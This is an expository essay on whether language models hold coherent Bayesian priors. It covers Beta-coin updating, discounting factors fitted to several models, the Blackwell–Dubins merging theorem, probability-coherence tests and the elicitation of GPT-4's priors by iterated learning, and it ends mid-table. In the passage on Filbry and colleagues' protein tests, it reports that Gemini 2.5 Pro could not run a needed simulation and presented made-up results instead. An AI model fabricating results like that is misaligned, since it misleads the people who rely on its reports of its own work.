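The usual way to describe an uncertain belief about a coin is a Beta distribution. Let θ be the coin's unknown chance of heads. Beta(a, b) gives each value of θ a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1),

and its average is a/(a + b). A coin with chance θ produces a particular sequence of k heads and n − k tails with probability θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The numbers a and b therefore work like heads and tails that the agent has already counted, and the probability of heads on the next flip is

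(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Suppose a system starts with a Beta(7, 3) prior and its developer with Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of θ equally likely. The system's initial probability of heads is 0.70 and the developer's is 0.50. After 5 heads in 10 flips, the system's probability is 12/20, or 0.60, and the developer's is still 0.50. After 50 heads in 100, the system's is 57/110, or about 0.518. When half of n flips are heads, the gap is 2/(n + 10), so it becomes negligible as n grows, even though the system and developer have learned nothing about each other's priors.

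The probability before any flips doesn't reveal how strong a prior is. Beta(700, 300) also starts at 0.70, but after 50 heads in 100 it is still at 0.68. We can only see the difference by giving the model some evidence.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced the description of the coin with a list of its flips, as few as three flips brought the models noticeably closer to the coin's actual chance of heads. Three flips would hardly have moved a prior like Beta(700, 300). A hundred flips brought the models closer still, but not all the way. Larger Pythia models learned no better from the flips, and the largest was often further from the right answer than the smaller ones.

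The closest later test used somewhat larger models, though they too date from 2024. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, that a coin had an unknown bias, then showed them 100 flips. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished more clearly between different coins. But the smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

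Forgetting earlier flips probably doesn't explain why the larger models overshot, because each request for a prediction included the running totals of heads and tails. The way the researchers presented the flips also mattered, although a Bayesian's answer would depend only on the totals. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model was off by an average of 26 percentage points when each message contained one flip, compared with 15 when each contained ten. No published study seems to have repeated these measurements of token probabilities on the leading models of 2026.

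Both studies use a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), to represent a sensible observer. The researchers did not ask the models' developers what they believed. After seven heads in ten flips, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.67 for the probability of heads. A developer who knows that ordinary coins are close to fair might start from something like Beta(500, 500), and the same flips would move her estimate only to 0.502. Samanta and colleagues told their models that the coin was biased, but Gupta and colleagues' sentences about flips seem to describe an ordinary coin. A model that hardly responded to those sentences would look like a poor Bayesian when judged against the uniform prior, even if it agreed with this developer.

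### A coin that changes halfway

Gupta and colleagues also showed the models a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. An observer who counts every flip equally ends up near 0.5, which is wrong for both halves. The models adapted faster. To describe their behaviour, the researchers added a discount factor γ, which shrinks both counts before each new flip:

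a ← γa + 1 if the flip is heads, and γa if it is tails,

b ← γb + 1 if the flip is tails, and γb if it is heads.

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Beta updating. With γ = 0.9, a flip loses a tenth of its remaining weight each time another arrives, so the order of the flips matters. If an agent with γ = 0.9 starts from Beta(5, 5) and sees five heads followed by five tails, it estimates the probability of heads at 0.42. In the reverse order, it estimates 0.58. An agent that weights all flips equally estimates 0.50 in both cases.

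The researchers found the value of γ that best matched each model. The last column gives 1 − γ, the share of the total weight that the latest flip carries after many flips.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Weight of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
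| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors and that their updating is broadly Bayesian. This is hard to reconcile with the lower half of the table. With a factor of 0.31, a prior worth ten flips has only 2% of the weight after five real flips, so it can't explain errors later in the sequence. If the coin's bias doesn't change, an agent that relies mainly on the last flip or two isn't updating correctly. The conclusion fits Llama 3.1 and Phi-2 better.

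The researchers also say that instruction tuning generally lowers the factor. It did for Gemma and Llama but raised Mistral's. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested the same three families on dice and on numbers drawn from a bell curve. They again found factors below 1, and lower ones after instruction tuning. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) fits a similar factor and compares it to the fading of human memory.

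But discounting old flips doesn't necessarily mean forgetting them. Someone who thinks that coins sometimes change should also give more weight to recent flips, and in these experiments the coin does change. Ten flips after the switch from 0.75 to 0.25, an observer who counts every flip equally still estimates the probability at about 0.66 on average, while one who discounts by a factor of 0.9 is already at 0.42. The model's probabilities for the next flip don't show whether it has a prior that allows for change or uses old evidence poorly. Zhang and colleagues' tests don't settle this either, because their dice and bell curves also changed halfway.

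More recent models can use earlier evidence better if they reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models look for a biased button among four. That button shows red 90% of the time, and the others do so half the time. Players press buttons for up to 15 rounds and then choose one. The researchers fitted a memory parameter that is zero for a player who weights all rounds equally.

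With extended reasoning, the models' parameters moved close to zero. Many of the weaker models gave too much weight to late evidence, but others gave too much to early evidence, which is the opposite of discounting. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 chose without extended reasoning had an average probability of only 52% of being the biased one, by Bayes' rule. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%. The test records which button a model chooses, so it measures how the model uses evidence better than it measures the probability the model would report.

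### When different priors stop mattering

The system at 0.518 and the developer at 0.50 are an example of merging, like the two versions of Solomonoff's prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem behind both cases in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for everything they might observe in an endless sequence. Suppose Q gives no event a probability of zero unless P does too. Then, with probability 1 according to P,

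max over A of |P(A | first t observations) − Q(A | first t observations)| → 0 as t grows,

where A can be any event, including one about the whole infinite future. (Strictly, the maximum is a least upper bound.) If the condition also holds in the other direction, neither agent gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, and both are certain in advance that their predictions will merge.

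To reach agreement, the agents only have to see the same evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule. They don't need to share a prior or talk to each other. So agreement between a developer and a system after a great deal of shared evidence is no sign that they started from the same prior.

Beta(7, 3) and Beta(1, 1) satisfy the condition in both directions because each spreads its probability over all values of θ between 0 and 1. A developer who is certain the coin is exactly fair does not satisfy it. If the coin lands on heads 70% of the time, her estimate stays at 0.50 forever while the system's approaches 0.70.

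A less obvious failure occurs even if she is right about the coin. A uniform prior gives probability zero to any single value of θ, including exactly 0.5. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the certain developer and a system that started from Beta(1, 1) both give the next flip a 50% chance of heads. But the developer gives a probability of more than 99.9% that heads will make up between 49.8% and 50.2% of the next million flips, while the system gives about 3%. More flips will bring the system's answer closer to hers, but there will always be a longer run of future flips on which they disagree as much. If the system had reserved even 1% of its prior for an exactly fair coin, the theorem would apply.

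*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging in this strong sense. The guarantee holds "with probability 1" only according to one of the agents' own probabilities. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, on its usual reading, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a sequence that the agent had ruled out, such as Putnam's string. A hundred flips can also be far too few for opinions to merge, as the prior Beta(700, 300) shows.

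### A system that never settles

Now suppose the system starts from Beta(7, 3) but discounts with a factor of 0.9. Its two counts always add up to ten, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so each head moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1, and each tail moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. After 50 flips, the original estimate of 0.70 has only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the weight. Discounting makes systems lose their priors sooner and agree with one another sooner. If another system started from Beta(5, 5) and saw the same 50 flips, the two estimates would differ by 0.001 if both systems discounted by this factor and by 0.033 if neither did.

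It doesn't bring them to the right answer, however. Once the system has lost its prior, the variance of its estimate is

θ(1−θ) × (1−γ)/(1+γ).

For a fair coin and a factor of 0.9, the variance is 0.25 × 0.1/1.9 = 0.013, so the standard deviation is about 0.11. The estimate keeps moving between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, and often outside that range, however many flips the system sees. The estimate of a developer who counts every flip has a standard deviation of about 0.016 after a thousand flips, and this keeps shrinking with more flips. The typical gap between the two estimates therefore stays at about 0.11. With the factor fitted to the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the gap would be about 0.36.

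This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because the discounting rule breaks their condition. Suppose the system produces its own flips, drawing heads each time with the probability it currently gives to heads. The expected change in its estimate is then always zero, and by a standard theorem, such an estimate must converge if it stays between 0 and 1. Each flip moves it a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1, so it can converge only to one of those values. If the system follows the rule exactly, it therefore gives probability 1, before the first flip, to the coin eventually landing on the same side for ever, while the developer gives this probability zero.

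A real language model probably has no such belief. The experiments fitted the rule to predictions of the next flip, over 100 or 200 flips, and a model's probabilities for related questions are often inconsistent with each other. But even over a few hundred flips, the predictions of a model that discounts earlier flips this heavily won't stay close to those of a developer who doesn't.

### Questions with only a few flips

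Coin experiments work well for studying how a model uses evidence, because researchers can supply as many flips as they like and know exactly how much each one should count. For the same reason, these experiments show little about how much a prior matters when evidence is scarce.

Suppose a developer and a system are estimating the probability that a bill will pass. For bills of this kind, the developer starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and the system from Beta(7, 3). They find three comparable bills, one of which passed. The developer's estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the system's from 0.70 to 0.62, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.22. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, but the developer's estimate moved further because the developer's prior was weaker. A hundred comparable bills would bring the estimates closer together, but there may never be that many.

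Observers may also disagree about which bills are comparable. One may treat a bill from another decade as good evidence while another considers it almost irrelevant, so the two can read the same record and update by different amounts. This disagreement is part of their priors too, but a test with coins leaves it out because everyone can agree that each flip counts equally if the coin doesn't change.

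The preference for heads doesn't carry over to such questions either. If it comes from how people write about coins, it gives us no reason to expect the same model to be too optimistic about bills or tumours.

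## Language models asked related questions: do the probabilities fit together?

Researchers can ask a language model several related questions and check whether any single prior could have produced all the answers. They can do this even for questions such as whether a bill will pass, where nobody can calculate the right probability the way researchers could for a coin after a known series of flips. If no single prior could have produced the answers, the model has no prior for its developers to share, at least in the exact sense that Aumann's theorem requires.

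### What a single prior requires

The simplest test is to ask a model for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which must add up to 100% under any prior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate chat, how likely China was not to. Gemini answered 35% and 88%, which add up to 123%.

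The bookmaker from the urn example could exploit this without a second customer. If Gemini treats its probabilities as fair prices, he can sell it a ticket on a blockade for 35 cents and a ticket on no blockade for 88 cents. Exactly one ticket will win and pay a dollar, so he keeps 23 cents whatever China does. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the buyer a Dutch book.

Another test uses events that contain one another. If Nvidia's share price closes below $140 on some day, it also closes below $150 on that day, so the lower price can't be the more likely one. Researchers call this requirement monotonicity. A further test describes one event in two ways, such as "at least 1,000 deaths" and a death toll that reaches "four figures", which should get the same probability. The three models that Filbry and colleagues tested failed all of these tests on some questions when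 each question had its own chat:

| Pair of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades Taiwan; China doesn't | 35%, 88% | 15%, 80% | 20%, 90% |
| Nvidia closes below one price; below a price $10 lower | 80%, 90% | 70%, 80% | 30%, 60% |
| At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict; the toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% | 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% |

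For probabilities to fit together, they must also change with new evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. In one of the same team's tests, Gemma had to identify an invented protein. The prompt gave four candidates, equal prior probabilities, and the distribution of a measurement for each candidate. After one measurement, Bayes' rule gave two of the candidates 96.7% and 3.3%, or odds of 29 to 1. Gemma, answering immediately, gave them 64.3% and 35.7%, or 1.8 to 1. It picked the right protein but gave the measurement far too little weight.

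The last requirement is that an agent's present estimate equal the average of its possible next estimates, weighted by the probabilities it gives them. Suppose a system gives heads a probability of 0.60 and would move to 0.70 after seeing heads but stay at 0.60 after seeing tails. By its own probabilities, its average estimate after one more flip will be 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.66. If it can predict that the next flip will raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already. Statisticians call a sequence of estimates that always meets this requirement a martingale. A system with a Beta(6, 4) prior meets it, because its estimate would move to 7/11 after heads and 6/11 after tails, and the weighted average of these is 0.60. Aaronson's point about conversations also rests on the fact that a Bayesian can't predict which way her own opinion will move.

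A language model can't violate this condition for a fixed piece of text. Before it has written the second word, its probability for the third is by definition an average over the second words it might write. The system in the example violates the condition only if we assume that all flips of the coin have the same unknown chance of heads. It gives heads a higher probability on the second flip than on the first, which would be coherent for someone who thought the chance of heads rises between flips. A failure therefore shows that the model's predictions don't come from a prior over coins with a fixed bias, though they could still come from some other probability distribution.

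### Imaginary patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built an experiment on the martingale condition. In their motivating example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to invent the other 50, one at a time, and uses the completed trial to decide whether to continue. The patients' order carries no information, so the model's prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100. If the average prediction drifts as the model reads its own invented patients, the model is treating them as new information.

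The researchers tested this with coins, with numbers from a bell curve, and with short descriptions of patients who had or lacked a symptom and a disease. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. In the coin test, a model saw 50 flips and then generated 25 or 100 more. They compared its behaviour with that of a Bayesian who started from a uniform prior, though the choice of prior hardly affected the comparison after 50 flips.

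Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian's range, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. More models left it over 100 flips. With bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so with patients. The larger GPT-3 did better on coins than either of its successors. The researchers thought the successors' instruction tuning might explain this.

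Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, but their evidence from coin flips is weaker than this conclusion suggests. As they point out, small errors build up over a long run. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each flip has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. Such a model would approximate a Bayesian fairly well over the next few predictions but poorly by the hundredth.

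The test can also be too lenient. It passes a system that discounts old flips, even though no prior over coins with a fixed bias could produce that system's answers. The system passes because the expected change in its estimate is zero when it generates its own flips. Falck and colleagues also measured how much the generated futures varied from run to run, which could detect such a system. For a Bayesian, this variation shrinks steadily as the number of real flips grows, but for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly.

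### Do larger models contradict themselves less?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested Bayes' rule without supplying any probabilities. They measured everything from the models themselves. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For two possibilities c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

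log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)].

The left side is how far the evidence moved the model's log-odds, and the right side is how far it should have moved them. The researchers computed each probability from the model's token probabilities in a separate prompt. They did this for 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and earlier conversation in ten categories, then calculated the correlation between the two sides and fitted a line to the points. A perfect Bayesian would have a correlation and slope of 1.

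| Family | Billions of weights | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 15 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Coherence by this measure increased with model size and with scores on four of six standard tests of ability. All the models were pretrained but not post-trained, and none had more than 15 billion weights.

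The correlation can overstate how closely a model follows Bayes' rule. A model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would get a perfect correlation of 1 while violating the rule every time. The slopes show that the models did move too little. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three. That model also moved in the wrong direction in roughly a quarter of cases. Imran and colleagues mention an earlier comparison, based on the size of the errors, that found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

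Some of the shortfall may come from the prompts rather than the models. The prompt for P(x | c) named the author first and the preference second, and the prompt for P(c | x) reversed the order. People may not write the two versions equally often, so even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test. This is because Bayes' rule applies to facts about a reader, whereas the model's probabilities are about what a writer will put next.

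### Answering the same question over and over

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) applied the martingale condition to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer one question from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday matters, many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible each time. Because the question had only a few options, they could read the exact probability of each from the model.

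Averaged over many runs, these probabilities drifted during about the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers could remove most of the drift by starting with five answers in the prompt, sampled from the model as usual. They also trained models to be stable from the beginning, and report that this improved coherence without reducing accuracy.

The drift makes it hard to say which probabilities are the model's own. If a model starts at 0.60 for an option and levels off at 0.70, a developer who gives the option 0.60 agrees only with the model's starting probability. Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the coherent ones, though they note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

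For a question with one right answer, even a true martingale would be too weak a standard. A person who picks an answer at random according to her own probabilities learns nothing from the pick, so her probabilities shouldn't change in any run. A martingale only has to stay the same on average. Suppose a model's probability for an option is that option's share of the votes, which starts at six out of ten, and each answer the model gives adds a vote for that answer. If it chooses the option four times in a row, its probability rises to 10/14, or 0.71. Other runs go the other way, and the average stays at 0.60. This model passes the test even though its probabilities shift toward whatever it happened to answer first.

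### Two sets of probabilities from one model

A model's coherence also depends on how researchers read its probabilities. Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, September 2026) compared two ways of reading them for Qwen3.8-27B. One used the probability that the answer's first word would be "yes", and the other used the number the model wrote when asked for a probability. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In some items, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked the model whether it applied and whether it didn't.

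The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 1. When the probabilities were read from the first word of the model's answer, the sums were off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For entailment, the label meaning that one sentence follows from the other, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". When the model wrote out its probabilities, the sums were off by 0.122. The first-word sums were too low, averaging 0.74, while the written ones were too high, averaging 1.05.

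Li and colleagues ran the same test on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev missed by 0.064. It gives slightly different answers when someone repeats a question word for word, but this would account for a miss of only about 0.013. When the researchers asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average rather than 1. Training a model to output probabilities evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they come from a single prior. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's answers to complementary questions added up almost perfectly, so some of these failures may already be rare in stronger chat models.

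### Separate chats and one chat

The October 2026 paper by Filbry and colleagues, which supplied the Taiwan example, covers questions that developers and systems might disagree about. The researchers took most of them from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and wrote the negations and rewordings themselves. They tested opposites, nested events and rewordings, with ten scenarios for each.

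When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every model failed more than half the scenarios on almost every test. When all the related questions were asked in the same chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. It also fell for Qwen 2.5, the oldest of the three and the only one without a reasoning mode.

The figures for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure and left some randomness in the models' answers, so a model might have failed just by answering the same question differently twice. Some pairs also weren't related in the way the test assumed. One asked whether Elon Musk would "be removed" as head of Tesla and whether he would still hold the job in January. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities could add up to less than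 100%. Another pair treated courts that "block" a rule and courts that "strike down" a rule as the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's 70% for the first and 60% for the second are therefore coherent, but none of these flaws explains the 35% and 88%.

The single-chat results have a different weakness. Once Gemini has given a blockade a 35% probability, it can get the probability of no blockade by subtraction. This is useful evidence that it can apply the rule. But if the other question had come first and Gemini had answered 88% as before, subtraction would have put a blockade at 12%. Both chats would be coherent, but their probabilities for the same event would differ by 23 percentage points, because each chat would have its own prior, set by whichever question came first.

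A developer can still compare her probabilities with such a system's, but only as precisely as the system's answers allow. The coherent probability of a blockade that comes closest to both of Gemini's answers is halfway between 12% and 35%, or 23.5%. If she thinks a blockade has a 5% chance, she disagrees with Gemini however the question is put. If she says 25%, she's above one answer and below the other, so neither of them can be said to give a blockade the higher probability. Hellman's measure of almost common priors assumes that each agent has a prior, but here part of the distance is between Gemini's own answers.

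### Can a model use a prior that someone gives it?

Filbry and colleagues' tests of Bayes' rule used smaller open models: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4. When the models had to answer immediately, none updated accurately. In a guessing game about animals, each model's judgments of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far soon diverged from what Bayes' rule implied from the model's own probabilities for each separate answer.

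The three newer models that could reason at length before answering did much better when they did so. With this reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent across up to ten questions about animals. In the protein example, it gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%, and over whole series of experiments it identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian. Most of its remaining errors were in arithmetic.

In a harder version, no formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and reported made-up results instead. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%.

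The researchers supplied the prior in the protein tests, so the results concern how the models update rather than their own opinions. But the results suggest a way to avoid the problem of incoherent priors. A developer who can write down her prior and what each piece of evidence would mean can put both in the prompt, and a system that reasons well will use them. The small models in the coin experiments mostly ignored a stated bias, but the models in the protein tests followed much more complicated instructions. This method still requires the developer to know her own prior, and few people could state one for the politics of Taiwan.

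### Are there any beliefs to be coherent?

In an undated draft, *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models because they have no beliefs. In his view, beliefs are about the world, whereas a model's output is sampled from a distribution over pieces of text. A model may write that rain has a 70% chance because this is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned 0.7 to rain. When a model changes its answer during a debate, he argues, it computes a new output from scratch from a longer prompt rather than revising a belief. Finally, he thinks beliefs need a subject who has a stake in the outcome and acts on them.

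Konigsberg calls the divergence between two models pseudo-disagreement. When Ann and Ben genuinely disagree under Aumann's conditions, Ann can learn something about what Ben has seen from his probability. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have seen the same things, and their answers differ only because of random sampling. Two different models compute different functions because their architecture and training differ, but Konigsberg doesn't count this as having different evidence. In both cases, he says, the divergence is information about the models, not the world. He accepts that it can help with searching for answers or show that a question is hard.

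This last conclusion doesn't follow, even if models have no beliefs. He compares a network whose internal workings track the truth to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing that it's cold. But we learn the temperature from thermometers, since anything that correlates with the truth is evidence about it.

Suppose one model predicts "pass" for 80% of the bills that go on to pass and for 30% of those that fail. If a developer starts at even odds and the model predicts that a bill will pass, she should raise her odds to 8 to 3, or 73%. A second model, which predicts "pass" for 60% of the bills that pass and 40% of those that fail, predicts that this bill will fail. If the two models' errors are independent, she should multiply her odds by 0.4/0.6, which lowers her probability to 64%. She can learn from the models' disagreement in this way without deciding whether either model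 believes anything.

It is also hard to distinguish different functions from different evidence. If one model has learned from local newspapers that three senators changed sides, it stores that information as a change in its weights, much as a reader stores it in her brain. Konigsberg's argument works better for networks that differ only in their seeds. But averaging such networks improved their predictions in the experiments on scarce data, so one network's output contained something useful that another's lacked.

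He's right that repeated samples from one model soon stop being informative. Once a developer knows that the model answers "yes" 70% of the time, she learns nothing from the next "yes". He's also right that agreement between models trained on the same text is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent experts, but it still counts as some evidence.

A system can provide good evidence without sharing a prior with its developers, however. A thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature, but a thermometer has no prior, and its reading doesn't change in response to someone else's estimate.

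### Priors as dispositions

A common view in decision theory is that an agent's probabilities are whatever best represents its dispositions to bet and choose. They don't have to be stored as a list of numbers, and we don't find such a list in people's heads either. This view fits the dispositional reading of a prior that Lederman describes, and it answers some of Konigsberg's points. A trained network with fixed weights has very stable dispositions even though it computes each answer afresh, because those dispositions consist of how it would respond to each possible prompt. Similarly, a Bayesian who forgot her posterior every night and recalculated it each morning from her prior and a full record of the evidence would hold the same opinions as one who updated as each piece of evidence arrived.

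On this view, the coherence tests help settle whether a model has a prior, since they measure how well any single set of probabilities can represent its answers. For the models tested, a single set represents the answers only roughly across separate chats and better within one chat. Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, because people fail these tests too. Li and colleagues mention the well-known finding that people's probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities tend to add up to more than one, as Jev's did. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent.

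Other philosophers require more than good representation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for when something inside a language model counts as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects the model could be expected to know about, be coherent, and work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. Konigsberg's thermometer could meet the accuracy standard but is unlikely to meet the others.

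In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, such as a simple form of poker. They trained probes, small statistical models that read a network's internal activity, to predict facts like an opponent's card. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the language models' own answers to the same question.

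That result supports the accuracy of the internal estimates, but the results for use and coherence were poor. The models' moves changed only slightly when the researchers altered the internal activity, and in about 95% of games a player who acted optimally on the probes' readings would have scored more than the model did. The estimates also drifted away from Bayesian updating in longer games. Sobotka and colleagues use "beliefs" in the game-theoretic sense and don't claim that these estimates are beliefs in the philosophical sense. Their results partly support Konigsberg, who argues that a model's statements aren't reports of what it represents internally.

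Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street are more cautious in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024). They think scientists who say a model is 70% confident usually mean it literally, and that models may well have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their main doubt is that, even if a model has real confidence, researchers could miss it when they ask the model for a number, count how often it repeats an answer, or read its token probabilities.

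The results for Qwen3.8-27B support this doubt. Two of those methods gave different probabilities for the same statements and erred in opposite directions, so at most one can be measuring the model's confidence correctly. A developer who wants to know whether Qwen shares her probability for a tumour has to choose which number to compare with hers, and her choice could decide whether they appear to agree.

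## GPT-4's elicited priors compared with people's

Researchers can also try to recover a model's prior through iterated learning, which doesn't require asking the model for probabilities. They ask it for a prediction, use the answer to generate the data in the next prompt, and repeat this many times. Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the last, and psychologists later used it to study people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4 and compared the results with those for people.

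### A chain of guesses about lifespans

In one chain of prompts, each prompt gives a man's age and asks GPT-4 what age he might reach. If GPT-4 answers 80, a program picks an age between 1 and 80, with every age equally likely, and the next prompt asks about a man of that age.

The program draws an age d from p(d | h), where h is the lifespan, and a Bayesian who answered by sampling from her posterior would draw h from p(h | d). Redrawing one variable at a time while holding the other fixed is called Gibbs sampling. If the lifespans in many chains already follow the learner's prior, p(h), then once the program has drawn the ages, each pair has probability p(h) × p(d | h). By Bayes' rule this equals p(d) × p(h | d), so replacing each h with a fresh draw from p(h | d) leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, and the lifespans still follow the prior. If the lifespans start with a different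 distribution, they move towards the prior, provided that the chain can get from any lifespan to any other.

Suppose a learner thinks that 20% of men die at 40 and the rest at 80. An age below 40, such as 30, is twice as likely to come up if the lifespan is 40, because there are half as many ages to pick from. Seeing one raises the learner's odds on a death at 40 from 1:4 to 1:2, so it answers "40" a third of the time. For any age over 40, it answers "80". If the next age is then picked at random from the lifespan just given, the next answer is 40 with probability 1/3 after an answer of 40, and 1/6 after an answer of 80. If all the chains start at 40, the share answering "40" falls to 33%, then 22%, then 20.4%. If they all start at 80, it rises to 17%, then 19%, then 19.9%. Both shares approach 20%, the learner's prior probability of a death at 40.

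This works only if the learner samples its answers. When asked what age a man might reach, a person would more naturally give a best guess instead of sampling, and here the best guess is 80 at every age. A learner that did this would always answer "80", and the researcher would recover a prior without any early deaths. GPT-4's prompt asked for a prediction and didn't mention sampling, and language models tend to sample badly anyway.

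The researcher also has to know how the learner thinks the data arise, because a wrong assumption can change where a chain settles (*PriorProbe*, 2026). The lifespan prompt may have this problem, since it asks about "a random T-year-old man". In the example, every man lives to 30, so 20% of 30-year-olds will die at 40. A learner that reads the prompt as asking about a random 30-year-old has no reason to raise that figure to a third. Its chain settles at 11% instead of 20%, although it answers each question correctly.

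### How well did the recovered priors fit?

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. They kept the temperature at 1, so that GPT-4 drew each word with the probability it had computed.

One task concerned causes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had switched on a gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had done so with it. It then estimated how many of 100 fragments would switch the gene on without the protein. For 100 fragments where the gene was off, it estimated how many the protein would switch on. These answers give the strength of the background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁. In the generative version, where the protein can only switch the gene on, the chance of seeing it on in the protein's presence is

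1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁).

If the gene is on in 4 of 16 fragments without the protein and in 12 of 16 with it, the estimates from the data alone are w₀ = 0.25 and w₁ = 0.67. In the preventive version, where the protein can only keep the gene off, the chance that the gene is on with the protein present is w₀(1 − w₁). A program used GPT-4's estimates to generate the next set of fragments.

The chains settled after seven or eight steps on distributions that looked much like those from people. Zhu and Griffiths made this comparison by eye, in this task and the others, because they had only published figures of the human results. Four other cover stories, including one about whether music makes dogs wag their tails, gave similar distributions.

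A better test is whether the recovered prior predicts GPT-4's answers to new questions. The researchers varied the number of fragments and compared GPT-4's answers with those of Bayesian reasoners using three priors: a uniform prior, a "sparse and strong" prior that favours few causes with large effects, and the prior recovered from the chains.

| Prior | Error, generative | Error, preventive | Correlation, generative | Correlation, preventive |
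|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
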